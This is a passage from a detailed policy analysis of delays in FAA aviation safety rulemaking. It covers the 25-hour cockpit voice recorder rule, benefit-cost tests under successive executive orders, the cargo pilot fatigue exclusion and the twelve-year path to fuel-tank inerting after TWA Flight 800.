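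An average of three years can include some very long waits. Featherston and colleagues found 15 recommendations that had been open for more than a decade. If 51 of each year's 56 recommendations took 2.4 years to close and the other five took 13 years, about 187 would be open at any time, 15 of them for more than ten years, as in the real figures. The slow group would make up 9 per cent of the recommendations issued but 35 per cent of those open. Other combinations would fit the figures too, but this one shows that the FAA could eventually adopt every recommendation and still take 13 years to adopt some of them.

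The acceptance rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. Some Embraer pilots used to clip heavy chart binders above the lever that steers the aircraft on the ground. If a binder fell onto the lever, the aircraft could swerve off the runway. The NTSB asked the FAA for a safety alert, and the FAA issued one. That alert counts as much toward the rate as the rule that followed the crash of American Airlines 587 in New York in November 2001. The pilot had moved the rudder rapidly from side to side until the tail broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB asked for stricter design standards in 2004, and the FAA published the final rule in November 2022.

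The FAA may also adopt recommendations only in part. After a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, the NTSB sent the FAA 11 recommendations. The FAA carried out most of them. The NTSB closed two after judging the FAA's response unacceptable, because the FAA had applied the changes to airlines but not to other flights for hire. One of the two would have required equipment to warn pilots that they were on the wrong runway.

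Cost is a common reason for refusal, but not the only one. Featherston and colleagues searched the correspondence on recommendations where the NTSB had judged the FAA's response unacceptable. They found the word "cost" in 90 cases, at least a fifth of the total by their other figures, and a reference to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. These counts are a crude measure, since a letter can mention cost even when cost didn't decide the outcome. One refusal that the NTSB recorded in 2025 was of a change that would have cost almost nothing. The NTSB had asked the FAA to define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" in its regulations, so that operators could not misuse an exemption meant for business flights. The FAA thought its existing guidance to inspectors was enough and preferred to keep its discretion.

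### The 25-hour cockpit voice recorder

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation and other sounds in a loop, replacing the oldest sound with new. Early models held 30 minutes. In a serious crash the aircraft usually loses power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last part of the flight. After a near miss, the aircraft stays powered and may fly again, so the recorder erases the evidence unless somebody switches it off. A longer recording therefore helps most with events that killed nobody, which proactive safety depends on.

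The NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) says the board asked for two-hour recorders in new aircraft in 1996 and in existing aircraft in 1999. The Air Current incorrectly dates the first request for 25-hour recorders to 1999. The NTSB closed both two-hour requests in October 2008, after the FAA had issued a rule. In August 2002, it also asked for a change to checklists so that crews would switch off the recorder after an incident. The FAA sent airlines a notice, and the NTSB closed that request in 14 months, compared with nine to 12 years for the new equipment.

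The cheap remedy did not fully work, because it relied on people realising at once that something serious had happened. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach. A two-hour recording could also be too short even when the crew did everything right, because more than half of US flight time in 2017 was on flights longer than that.

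In October 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require 25-hour voice recorders in all new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. It also asked for them by January 2024 in existing aircraft that must carry both a voice recorder and a flight data recorder. The European Union had decided in 2015 to require 25 hours in large aircraft built from 2021, enough to cover the longest flights and the time on the ground before and after. The NTSB acknowledged that 25 hours would not have been enough in some of its cases, because the aircraft had run longer than that before investigators heard about the event.

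In December 2023, the FAA proposed a rule that covered only new aircraft. The NTSB (2024) objected that an aircraft can fly for more than 40 years, so evidence would still be lost for decades. It listed 14 more investigations since 2018 in which recordings were lost, including those of seven serious runway incidents in 2023 and the Alaska Airlines flight whose door plug came off in January 2024.

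The main dispute was over the cost of retrofitting existing aircraft. In its proposal, the FAA assumed 29,561 aircraft, while the NTSB estimated that its request covered only about 13,500. The FAA reduced its figure to 23,273 in the final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Much of the remaining gap arose because the FAA included small aircraft with six to nine seats, most of which the NTSB had left out on purpose. The NTSB's search also missed cargo aircraft without passenger seats.

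Equipping existing aircraft at about $25,000 per recorder would cost $582 million on the FAA's count of the fleet, or about $338 million on the NTSB's, before any extra labour. New aircraft need a recorder anyway, so fitting one that records for longer adds at most $5,209 per aircraft, or $151 million in total over 20 years. The FAA did not estimate how many lives either change would save, because it could not predict what investigators would learn from the extra recordings. Instead, it calculated that the rule for new aircraft would cover its costs by preventing five deaths, using the department's value of $13.7 million for each death prevented. The FAA discounted the future costs but not the value of the lives saved in future. If neither is discounted, the rule would need to prevent 11 deaths. Equipping existing aircraft would need to prevent about 42 on the FAA's count of the fleet, or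 25 on the NTSB's.

Pilots' unions objected for a different reason, fearing that employers or prosecutors would misuse a full day of conversation, some of it from unrelated earlier flights, and that pilots would speak less freely as a result. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to punish pilots, but conceded that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once the airline has it back.

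In May 2024, before the FAA had finished its rule, Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in both new and existing airliners. The law followed several close calls in which recordings had been lost. The FAA's final rule, issued in February 2026, still covered only new aircraft. The FAA said it left out existing aircraft because Congress had told it not to change the scope of its proposal in response to the law, and because the costs needed more study. *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an FAA notice of August 2026, sets out the current position.

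| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | If new | If already in service |
|---|---|---|
| Airline aircraft, and other airliners with 30 or more seats | Built from 16 May 2025 | By 16 May 2030 |
| Others of 27,000 kg or more, with fewer than 30 seats | Built from 2 February 2027 | No requirement |
| Others under 27,000 kg | Built from 2 February 2029 | No requirement |

The 2030 deadline is binding without any further FAA rule. The NTSB has closed its request on new aircraft as acceptable but is still pressing the FAA on existing ones. It wrote in its article on the new rule that most aircraft in service would keep two-hour recorders unless their owners upgraded them voluntarily. This leaves out the 2030 deadline and is true only of aircraft the law doesn't cover, such as many business jets. If airlines meet the deadline, they will finish upgrading their existing aircraft more than 11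 years after the NTSB's request.

### Is slow deliberation worth the wait?

Huerta, the former FAA head, told The Air Current that rulemaking is "intended to be slow and deliberate" so that regulators can avoid unintended consequences. He added that if safety were the only consideration, "there would be no aviation industry". His predecessor, Randy Babbitt, told Featherston and colleagues that the FAA has the will to act, but that protections built into the system sometimes slow it down. "Adopt the recommendations of the NTSB. You'll save lives," said Todd Inman, an NTSB member who had met the families of people killed in the 2025 Washington collision.

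Inman's advice does not account for other uses of the money. The NTSB is not required to consider them, and it also judges whether the FAA's response to a recommendation is acceptable. But the board does give cost some consideration, since it limited its request on existing aircraft partly to reduce the burden on their owners.

The recorder rule partly supports Huerta's argument. Manufacturers of smaller aircraft used the comment period to explain that they would need to certify new equipment, and the FAA gave them until 2029. The FAA also removed a claimed benefit after another manufacturer questioned it. But the public part of the process, from proposal to final rule, took only 26 months. The FAA had already taken 62 months to get from the NTSB's request to a proposal, although its own planned timetable allows at most 40 months for preparation, drafting and the first review. Europe had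 settled on the same standard for large new aircraft before the NTSB made its request, so the FAA did not have to work out from scratch whether 25-hour recorders were practical.

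## How does benefit-cost analysis hold back rules for accidents that have not happened?

The FAA must show that an expensive safety rule is worth its cost, which means estimating how many accidents would happen without it. It bases that estimate on past crashes. There is no such record for a hazard that has not yet killed anyone, and if the FAA cannot defend an estimate, the benefit may be counted as zero.

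### From President Carter to the ten-for-one order

The requirement comes mainly from presidents, not from Congress. The Air Current traced it to 1978, when Jimmy Carter ordered agencies not to "impose unnecessary burdens" on the economy. In 1981, Ronald Reagan barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh the potential costs". Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which is still in force, is looser. It requires only "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs, and it recognizes that some benefits and costs are hard to quantify. Barack Obama reaffirmed this in 2011 and allowed agencies to consider values such as fairness and human dignity. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014), a notice defending one of its rules, quotes the last three orders and adds that the agency has used benefit-cost analysis consistently since 1981.

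The change from "outweigh" to "justify" lets an agency adopt a rule whose measured benefits fall short of its cost if the agency can explain why the unmeasured benefits make up the difference. But a 1997 Transportation Research Board circular, cited by The Air Current, found that Clinton's order had "sharply increased" the number of analyses the FAA had to perform.

Donald Trump added a second test in a 2017 order that gave each agency a budget for the costs its rules could impose and required it to eliminate two rules for every new one. Neither requirement took account of benefits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). Joe Biden repealed the order on his first day in office. Trump revived the idea on 31 January 2025 in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), this time requiring agencies to eliminate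 ten rules for each new one.

Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews rules, explained the accounting in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025). The savings from the ten repeals must fully cover the cost of the new rule. Agencies must not subtract benefits such as lower medical bills from that cost, so preventing deaths does not reduce the savings they have to find. A cabinet department counts as a single agency, so the FAA can use savings from elsewhere in the Department of Transportation.

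Clark wrote that the 1993 order remains the main one and that agencies must still weigh benefits. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the ten-for-one requirement effectively replaces the older benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and savings. Formally, a costly new rule must now pass both tests. The FAA still applied the older one in its February 2026 voice-recorder rule, comparing the rule's cost with the deaths it might prevent.

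The guidance allows exceptions for safety emergencies and deadlines set by Congress, although usually the agency only gets more time to find the savings. This probably favours rules that follow a crash, because officials can more easily call a hazard an emergency once it has killed people.

Removing a rule has become faster. A memo of October 2025 gave the White House 28 days to review most deregulatory actions, compared with the usual maximum of 90, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. For rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful, the memo shortens the review to 14 days and drops the requirement for an analysis, according to the Cato Institute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had already replaced the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4, its manual for these analyses, with the 2003 edition, as the Center for Progressive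 Reform noted. As of late June 2026, OMB had listed no later memo on reviewing rules. In August, the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) put the total cost of the year's final rules at minus $1.1 trillion, meaning that estimated savings far exceeded new costs. The total does not measure the benefits that the repealed rules had provided.

### The calculation

In its simplest form, the expected benefit of a safety rule is

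B = p × L × e × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᵀ]

where p is the probability of the accident in any one year, L is the loss if it happens, e is the share of such accidents that the rule would prevent, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years the rule has an effect. The rule passes if B is at least as large as C, the present value of its cost.

The loss includes injuries, wrecked aircraft and, under FAA guidance, the cost of investigating the accident. Deaths usually make up most of it. The FAA prices them with the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the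 Department of Transportation updated in March 2026, sets the current value at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The value was $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012.

The department first set the value of a statistical life at $2.5 million in 1993, according to Gribbin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Its present method dates from 2013, when Trottenberg and Rivkin revised the earlier guidance in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*. The department now adjusts the figure each year for prices and real incomes. Inflation also raises the cost of equipment, so only the part of the increase that exceeds inflation makes a rule easier to justify.

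Discounting makes preventive rules look less worthwhile because airlines usually pay for equipment at the start, while the benefits arrive over decades. A benefit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $26 today at a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, and about $55 at 3 per cent. Analysts often show results at both rates, but the ten-for-one accounting uses only 7 per cent.

### An invented example

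Suppose engineers discover that a valve used throughout the airline fleet could fail and bring down an aircraft with 100 people on board. The deaths would cost $1.42 billion, at $14.2 million each, and the aircraft and other damage would cost another $80 million, so the loss from one accident, L, is $1.5 billion. Fitting a better valve to every aircraft would cost $400 million now and prevent 80 per cent of these accidents for 20 years. At a 7 per cent discount rate, $1 a year for 20 years is worth $10.59 today. The expected benefit is therefore about $12.7 billion multiplied by p, the annual probability of such an accident without the new valve.

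| What the FAA has to go on | Yearly probability | Expected benefit | Result at a cost of $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crashes in the past 20 years | 1 in 10 | $1,271 million | Passes |
| One crash in the past 20 years | 1 in 20 | $636 million | Passes |
| No crash, engineers' high estimate | 1 in 25 | $509 million | Passes |
| No crash, engineers' low estimate | 1 in 250 | $51 million | Fails |
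| No crash, accident count only | 0 | $0 | Fails |

The rows differ only in the evidence about the probability. The valve, its price and the number of people at risk are the same in each. The FAA can defend the probabilities in the first two rows by pointing to wreckage, but an airline that opposes the rule can attack the one in the third row as guesswork.

Setting the benefit equal to the cost and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

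p* = C ÷ (L × e × A)

A, the sum in square brackets, is 10.59. The answer is about 0.031 accidents a year, or one every 32 years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, it would be one every 45 years.

Twenty years without a crash are weak evidence of whether the true annual probability is above or below one in 32. If it were exactly one in 32, the chance of no crash in 20 years would still be slightly more than half. The FAA would need about 94 crash-free years to reject a probability of one in 32 with 95 per cent confidence, the level statisticians commonly use.

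Relying on past crashes can also produce rules that are not worth their cost. If the true annual probability of a crash were one in 250, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of at least one crash in 20 years. After one crash, the estimate based on that record would be one in 20, and the rule would easily pass a benefit-cost test. The FAA's estimate for cargo-hold equipment may have gone from failing to passing for this reason once it included the ValuJet deaths. The FAA also did not know the true probability when it had to forecast fuel-tank explosions after TWA Flight 800.

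### Recorders for small aircraft

Rules requiring flight recorders are especially hard to justify by benefit-cost analysis because a recorder can save lives only if investigators learn something from one crash that helps to prevent another. Small turbine aircraft crash much more often than airliners, but the FAA requires recorders on only some of them. The NTSB found no recording equipment on 83 per cent of the turbine aircraft in private, business and charter flying whose crews died in accidents it investigated between 2005 and 2020.

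In 1978 the NTSB asked for voice recorders in turbine aircraft that carry six or more passengers and need two pilots. In June 1982 the FAA replied that it estimated the benefits at only 0.4 times the cost. The NTSB disputed that figure on two grounds in *Safety Recommendations A-82-106 through -111* (1982). The FAA had counted a benefit only when the voice recorder was the only possible way to find an accident's cause, but investigators mostly use recordings alongside other evidence. The FAA had also valued a commuter aircraft at $213,000 and an air taxi at $137,000, when the cheapest new turboprop cost over $800,000.

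The first error was probably larger, because it removed whole accidents, including the deaths, from the calculation. The NTSB's letter also described a cost that the FAA's ratio seems to have missed. After a series of unexplained Learjet crashes, the FAA spent June 1980 to January 1981 re-examining the aircraft's certification and issued several directives, but the crashes continued. One NTSB member dissented from the new recommendations. He wanted wider use of recorders but opposed requiring them on aircraft with fewer than ten passengers.

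In 2013, the NTSB asked for voice, video and data recorders in all turbine aircraft after a helicopter crash in Missouri that it could not fully explain. The FAA agreed that the data would be useful. But it said it had "no way of estimating the number of lives that could be saved", and weighed this against a cost of about $20,000 per aircraft, or $180 million in total, as The Air Current reported. It chose to encourage voluntary installation instead.

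The FAA could have calculated how many deaths the recorders would need to prevent to justify their cost. At the department's 2013 value of $9.2 million per death prevented, a cost of $180 million would require preventing about 20 deaths over the life of the equipment, before discounting. Preventing three crashes like that of the Cessna Caravan near Moscow, with eight deaths each, would exceed that number. A single discovery like the one about icing speeds from that aircraft's recorders might have been worth the programme's whole cost, though nobody can know how often recorders would lead to one.

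The FAA agreed in 2019 to study whether a requirement for existing aircraft was feasible. In 2025 a committee of government and industry representatives was still discussing it.

### Cargo pilots and the fatigue rule

In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to use "the best available scientific information" about fatigue to limit pilots' hours. That September the FAA proposed a rule covering both passenger and cargo airlines. The final rule, completed in December 2011, requires ten hours of rest before duty and shortens the working day for pilots who fly at night. It applies only to passenger flights, though cargo airlines may opt in.

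In *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the FAA acknowledged that the causes of fatigue are "universal". But it left cargo operations out of the rule because including them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo accident would be worth $20.35 million to $32.55 million. The Independent Pilots Association, the union for UPS pilots, sued. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its cost figures and asked the court to wait while a government research centre checked them. The table shows the successive estimates in undiscounted 2011 dollars.

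| Analysis | Cargo: cost | Cargo: benefit | Passenger: cost | Passenger: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2011 | $306 million | $20–33 million | $390 million | $376–716 million |
| First revision, 2012 | $550 million | $5–31 million | $457 million | $401–757 million |
| Final revision, 2014 | $452 million | $3–10 million | $462 million | $401–757 million |

The FAA based its estimate of the cargo benefit on a single past accident. It first assumed that the rule would have been 75 per cent effective in preventing that accident. An association of cargo airlines then pointed out that the crew's schedule would have complied with the new limits, and the FAA reduced the figure to 15 per cent.

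Uncertainty about probability matters less here than it does for recorders. A cargo aircraft carries few people, so the loss from each accident (L) is small. On the original figures, the rule would have had to prevent between nine and 15 fatal cargo accidents in about a decade to cover its cost, which even a pessimistic forecaster would have struggled to defend. The better objection is that it is unfair to give two equally tired pilots different protection because of how many people they carry. The union's president refused to accept that Congress wanted action on fatigue "only if the price-is-right", as quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012). Its lawyers argued in court that cost alone could not justify a lower standard for cargo, according to AVweb's *Cargo Pilots Challenge FAA In Court*.

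The legal dispute was over whether the FAA could consider cost. Congress had listed 12 factors for the agency to consider, such as time zones and commuting, along with "any other matters" that the head of the FAA considered appropriate. The union argued that Congress had barred the FAA from considering cost by leaving it off the list, but the FAA argued that the final phrase allowed it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), three judges sided with the FAA, finding its reading of the statute reasonable and its analysis adequate. They relied on a doctrine of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a court hearing the case today would have to decide for itself what Congress meant.

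Congress ordered a fatigue rule but did not specify whom it should cover, and the FAA used the benefit-cost test to decide. The case is a partial exception to The Air Current's observation that orders from Congress typically bypass the test.

For passenger operations, the FAA's main estimate of the fatigue rule's benefit was $14 million below the cost. With discounting at 7 per cent, the shortfall grew to $50 million, on a cost of $297 million. The FAA adopted the rule anyway, arguing that benefits it had not quantified made up the difference. Two years later it told the NTSB that rules must have "a positive economic cost-benefit to society" and that it could not put a number on the benefit of recorders. Clinton's order had not changed. The FAA had more evidence on fatigue in passenger operations than on recorders, and a much smaller gap to explain, but in its letter it made the test sound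 stricter than it is.

### The defence of the test

Money that an airline spends on a small risk is not available for a larger one. At the 2012 value of a statistical life, safety measures whose benefits barely exceeded their costs would prevent about 50 deaths for $452 million. The cargo fatigue rule would have cost the same amount, but even on the FAA's high estimate, its benefits would have been worth about as much as preventing one death. Extra costs can also cause harm indirectly, which is part of the FAA's case against requiring child seats.

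This argument assumes that someone would spend the money on the better measure. The FAA has no fund to collect what cargo airlines save, and the airlines may give the money to shareholders or customers instead. The argument is more convincing when the FAA itself has to choose, for example when its staff have time to work on only one of two rules.

The other main defence of the test is that without it an agency could justify any rule by imagining a bad enough accident. In the valve example, an official who wanted the rule could assume a probability of one in 25, and an opponent one in 250. Under the test, both have to state their number and defend it in public. The cargo airlines' correction depended on this, since without a published analysis they would have had no effectiveness figure to challenge. Huerta, who headed the FAA when it refused the small-aircraft recorders, told The Air Current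 that the public sees safety as a yes-or-no question, while regulators must reduce risk to an "acceptable" level and need some way of deciding what that is.

### What critics would change

Few critics want to abolish the benefit-cost test. One remedy is to make more use of break-even analysis. The FAA would ask whether the probability of a valve failure is likely to be above one in 32 a year, rather than ask for the probability itself, and engineers could answer using near misses and test results. The FAA already does this sometimes. In 2014 it calculated that the fatigue rule for passenger flights would break even if it saved 85 lives in ten years, and in 2026 that longer voice recordings in new aircraft would need to prevent five deaths. Someone still has to judge whether five deaths is a plausible number, and an agency under pressure from industry can decide that it is not.

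The NTSB proposed a different change in 2016, when it repeated its request for small-aircraft recorders. It conceded that the lack of a recorder "will never cause an accident", but wanted the FAA to count safety improvements that nobody could have made without the recorded data. In principle, the FAA could estimate this benefit by multiplying the number of recorded crashes by the share that reveal a hazard investigators would otherwise miss, and then by the deaths prevented by correcting each hazard. If one recording in 20 revealed such a hazard and each correction saved four lives, the recordings from about 100 crashes would help save the 20 lives needed to cover the 2013 cost. These figures are invented, but investigators could estimate real ones from crashes of aircraft that had recorders. The Air Current reported that the FAA did not try to count such benefits for another six years, and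 remained convinced that the recorders would fail the benefit-cost test.

Agencies could also check their estimates after a rule takes effect. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews rules, and Brian Mannix, a former Environmental Protection Agency official, wrote in 2018 that agencies rarely do. The cargo-hold rule suggests why such checks would be useful. The airlines' reported bill for that rule was $300 million, well above the FAA's estimate of $193 million in present value. Discounting over the three-year compliance period explains only part of the gap, although the two figures may not cover the same work. If the higher figure is right, the rule might have failed the FAA's own benefit-cost test.

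Benefits are harder to check than costs. An auditor can add up the invoices for new valves but cannot count the crashes they prevented, and if crashes were already rare, a period without any is weak evidence that the valves work. The auditor could instead compare how often the old and new valves fail in service, including failures that hurt nobody.

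## Why did fuel-tank inerting take twelve years after TWA Flight 800?

On 17 July 1996 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The FAA published a rule to prevent such explosions on 21 July 2008, twelve years later. Finding a system that airlines could afford took about seven and a half of those years, and proposing and finalizing the rule took about four and a half more. The FAA adopted the rule even though, by its own central estimate, the costs exceeded the benefits by $355 million.

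### A heated tank with almost no fuel in it

Many airliners have a centre fuel tank between the wings. On the 747 and several other Boeing and Airbus models, air-conditioning equipment sits below this tank and heats it. When Flight 800 left New York on a summer evening, its centre tank held a little warm fuel and a great deal of vapour.

Fuel vapour ignites only when mixed with air in the right proportion, and the proportion in a tank depends on temperature. According to the FAA's *Fuel Tank Ignition Prevention Measures* (1997), the mixture above ordinary jet fuel at sea level is too thin to burn below about 38°C and too rich above about 79°C. At 30,000 feet the flammable range drops to roughly 16 to 49°C, so a tank can become flammable during the climb without getting any warmer. Wing tanks are less dangerous because the air outside cools them. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's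 *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) estimated that wing tanks were flammable for about 5 per cent of operating time and heated centre tanks for up to 30 per cent.

An explosion also needs a spark, and the NTSB never established with certainty what ignited the vapour on Flight 800. It thought the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring. Designers had relied entirely on keeping sparks out of tanks. According to the FAA's research page *Fuel Tank Protection*, the NTSB named this reliance as a contributing factor.

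Fuel-tank inerting replaces some of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen so that a spark can't ignite the fuel vapor. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting* (1998) describes how an aircraft can make its own nitrogen. Compressed air from the engines passes through a bundle of very thin hollow tubes. Oxygen escapes through the tube walls more easily than nitrogen, so the gas that reaches the far end is mostly nitrogen. The system has to keep running in flight because outside air enters the tank as the engines use fuel and the aircraft descends.

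### Warnings before 1996

Fuel tanks had exploded before TWA Flight 800. In 1963 lightning ignited the fuel in a Boeing 707 over Elkton, Maryland, killing 81 people. In 1969 the FAA began work on an inerting system for a DC-9 airliner. The system protected the tanks but weighed 643 pounds (292 kilograms) and cost more than its estimated benefits. After a 1971 crash in Connecticut, in which 27 passengers survived the impact but died in the fire, the NTSB asked for devices to prevent fuel fires and explosions. A consumer group petitioned for inerting the next year, and in 1974 the FAA proposed to require it.

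The FAA later withdrew the proposal. An advisory committee it had set up in 1978 concluded that inerting would cost a great deal and achieve little, and an industry association estimated the cost at $19 billion up to 1996. The committee was mainly concerned with fires after crashes, when the tank has often broken open and nitrogen cannot help. It found only three in-flight explosions that inerting might have prevented, and engineers had since dealt with the specific cause of each.

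Fixing one cause at a time works only if investigators can find the cause. In 1990 the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded on the ground at Manila, killing eight people, and investigators never identified the source of ignition. As with Flight 800 six years later, the day was warm and the heated tank was nearly empty. The Manila explosion was a clear warning that keeping sparks out of tanks might not be enough. Still, the evidence of neglect is weaker than it was for cargo holds, where many aircraft already carried the remedy. The inerting systems that existed in 1990 were military ones, and the FAA had already judged inerting too expensive for airliners.

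### The advisory groups of 1998 and 2001

In December 1996 the NTSB sent the FAA four recommendations. It asked for design changes, such as inerting or insulation between tanks and hot equipment. Until those were ready, it wanted airlines to keep more fuel in the centre tank and to load it from cooler supplies on the ground. It also asked for new instructions to crews about tank temperatures and for gauges to display those temperatures.

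The FAA responded in April 1997 by asking for public comment. It said it was not considering any regulation and still thought the best protection was to keep ignition sources out of tanks. But it conceded that better technology and the recent explosions might now make inerting worth the cost.

In 1998 the FAA gave an advisory group of manufacturers, airlines, pilots and regulators six months to study the options. The group's inerting specialists estimated that on-board systems would cost between $32.6 billion and $37.3 billion over ten years. The main report used a lower figure, "at least $20 billion". Pumping nitrogen into centre tanks at the airport would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. The FAA initially estimated that future explosions would cost $2 billion over the same period if nothing changed. The group recommended a limit on flammable vapour in new designs and more study of existing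 aircraft. This fell far short of what the NTSB had wanted, as Lopez reported in *Flight International*.

Meanwhile, the FAA worked on eliminating ignition sources. In May 2001 it issued Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88 (SFAR 88), which required manufacturers to search their designs for faults that could ignite fuel vapour and to correct them. The reviews identified more than 200 possible ignition sources, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In March 2001, two months before the rule was issued, a Thai Airways 737 exploded at Bangkok airport, killing a flight attendant, while Thailand's prime minister and 148 other passengers were waiting to board. The rule was not a response to that explosion, because the FAA had announced its plan for it in late 1997.

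Three months later a second advisory group reported on inerting alone. Its co-chairs came from Boeing and British Airways, and about 70 experts had spent more than 50,000 hours on the work. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) advised against a rule for the time being and asked for more research. The table shows how the cost estimates changed.

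| Estimate | System | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, for the 1978 committee | Inerting | $19 billion | To 1996 |
| 1998 group | On-board, centre tank or all tanks | $32.6–37.3 billion | Ten years |
| 1998 group | Airport supply, centre tank | $3–4 billion | Ten years |
| 2001 group | Airport supply, heated centre tank | $10.4 billion | World fleet, 2005–2020 |
| 2001 group | Simplified on-board, heated centre tank | $9.9 billion | World fleet, 2005–2020 |
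| 2001 group | On-board, all tanks | $20.8 billion | World fleet, 2005–2020 |
| FAA, 2008 | On-board, heated centre tank | $1.0 billion | US fleet, 2008–2042 |

The 2001 group valued the benefits at between $0.2 billion and $0.4 billion, so even the best system would cost about 38 times as much as its benefits were worth. The benefits were low partly because the study period ended in 2020 and the group assumed that airlines would not finish installation until 2015. It also assumed that SFAR 88 alone would prevent 75 per cent of explosions, leaving only about one accident worldwide for inerting to prevent. Members did not all agree on this figure. The group also warned that nitrogen might suffocate between 24 and 81 maintenance workers over the period, but said it lacked the expertise to be confident of this. The FAA later dismissed the estimate because it drew on unrelated accidents, including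 one in which somebody connected nitrogen to a nursing home's oxygen supply.

Carol Carmody, the NTSB's acting chairman, told Flight International that she was disappointed and cited Bangkok as proof that centre tanks were still exploding. The National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation (NADA/F), an air-safety organisation with a seat on the advisory group, filed a formal dissent in March 2002 with a list of 27 known explosions. NADA/F's *Fuel Tank Inerting* credits the dissent with helping persuade the FAA to develop an affordable system. The dissent may have added pressure, but the FAA had started the crucial research in 1997.

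The critics were right about the hazard, but a more pessimistic forecast would not have changed the group's conclusion. Even if SFAR 88 had prevented no explosions, the benefits of inerting would have been at most four times as large. The cheapest system would still have cost $9.9 billion for a benefit of about $1 billion, so inerting could not come close to passing a cost-benefit test until it became much cheaper.

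### How much nitrogen is enough?

Military inerting systems protect fuel tanks from enemy fire, and their engineers usually aimed to cut the oxygen in the tank from the normal 21 per cent to 9 per cent. A faulty wire releases far less energy than an exploding shell, so an airliner might not need the same standard. The FAA's tests showed that 12 per cent was low enough at sea level. Its final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), sets the limit at 12 per cent up to 10,000 feet, rising to 14.5 per cent at 40,000 feet.

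A simple mixing model shows why three percentage points matter. Suppose the incoming gas mixes evenly with the contents of the tank, and the same volume of mixture leaves through the vent. The amount of gas needed, measured in tank volumes, is

N = ln[(21 − x) ÷ (c − x)]

where x is the percentage of oxygen left in the incoming gas and c is the target percentage. If the incoming gas is 5 per cent oxygen, reaching 9 per cent takes 1.39 tank volumes and reaching 12 per cent takes 0.83. The easier target therefore needs about 40 per cent less gas, which means smaller equipment and less air from the engines. This was important because the 2001 group had found that many aircraft could not spare enough air, electrical power or space.

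Airbus and several airline associations doubted that 12 per cent oxygen was safe, and other commenters noted that the chemical industry aims for 5 per cent. The FAA replied that a naval weapons centre had fired incendiary rounds into tanks at 12 per cent without igniting the vapour.

Ivor Thomas, an FAA scientist, developed a prototype inerting system that weighed between 100 and 200 pounds (45 to 90 kilograms). The FAA tested a system on an Airbus A320 in 2003, and in February 2004 its head, Marion Blakey, announced that the agency would require inerting on about 3,800 airliners. She expected this to cost $140,000 to $220,000 per aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Device Could End Jet Fuel Tank Peril* (2004), a Boeing spokeswoman called the finding about nitrogen "an 'Aha!' moment." Jim Hall, who had chaired the NTSB during the investigation of Flight 800, told the newspaper that the episode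 showed how inflated estimates make a regulator's job harder.

Hall had a point about the size of the error. The 2001 group attributed about 46 per cent of the accidents that inerting would prevent to the US fleet. That share of its $9.9 billion cost estimate is about $4.6 billion, while the FAA's 2008 estimate was $1 billion for a longer period. But the oxygen standard came partly from the FAA, which had instructed the group to treat a tank as inert only below 10 per cent oxygen unless it could produce data to support another figure. Companies that expected to pay for inerting had little reason to look for such data.

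### The arithmetic of the 2008 rule

The FAA published its proposed rule in November 2005 and the final rule in July 2008. The final rule limited how often a tank could be flammable, to 3 per cent of the time for most heated centre tanks, but did not require airlines to use nitrogen. New aircraft had to comply from about 2009. Airlines had until 2017 to modify existing passenger aircraft, or until 2018 if they agreed to cool parked aircraft with air supplied by the airport when it was available.

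The estimate for passenger aircraft starts from an assumed rate of one explosion per 100 million flight hours.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Passenger flight hours, 2008 to 2042 | 364 million |
| Explosions expected with no new measures | 3.64 |
| Explosions left if SFAR 88 prevents half | 1.82 |
| Of these, explosions on aircraft fitted with inerting | 1.52 |
| Average loss from one explosion | About $1 billion |
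| Present value of the benefits | $657 million |

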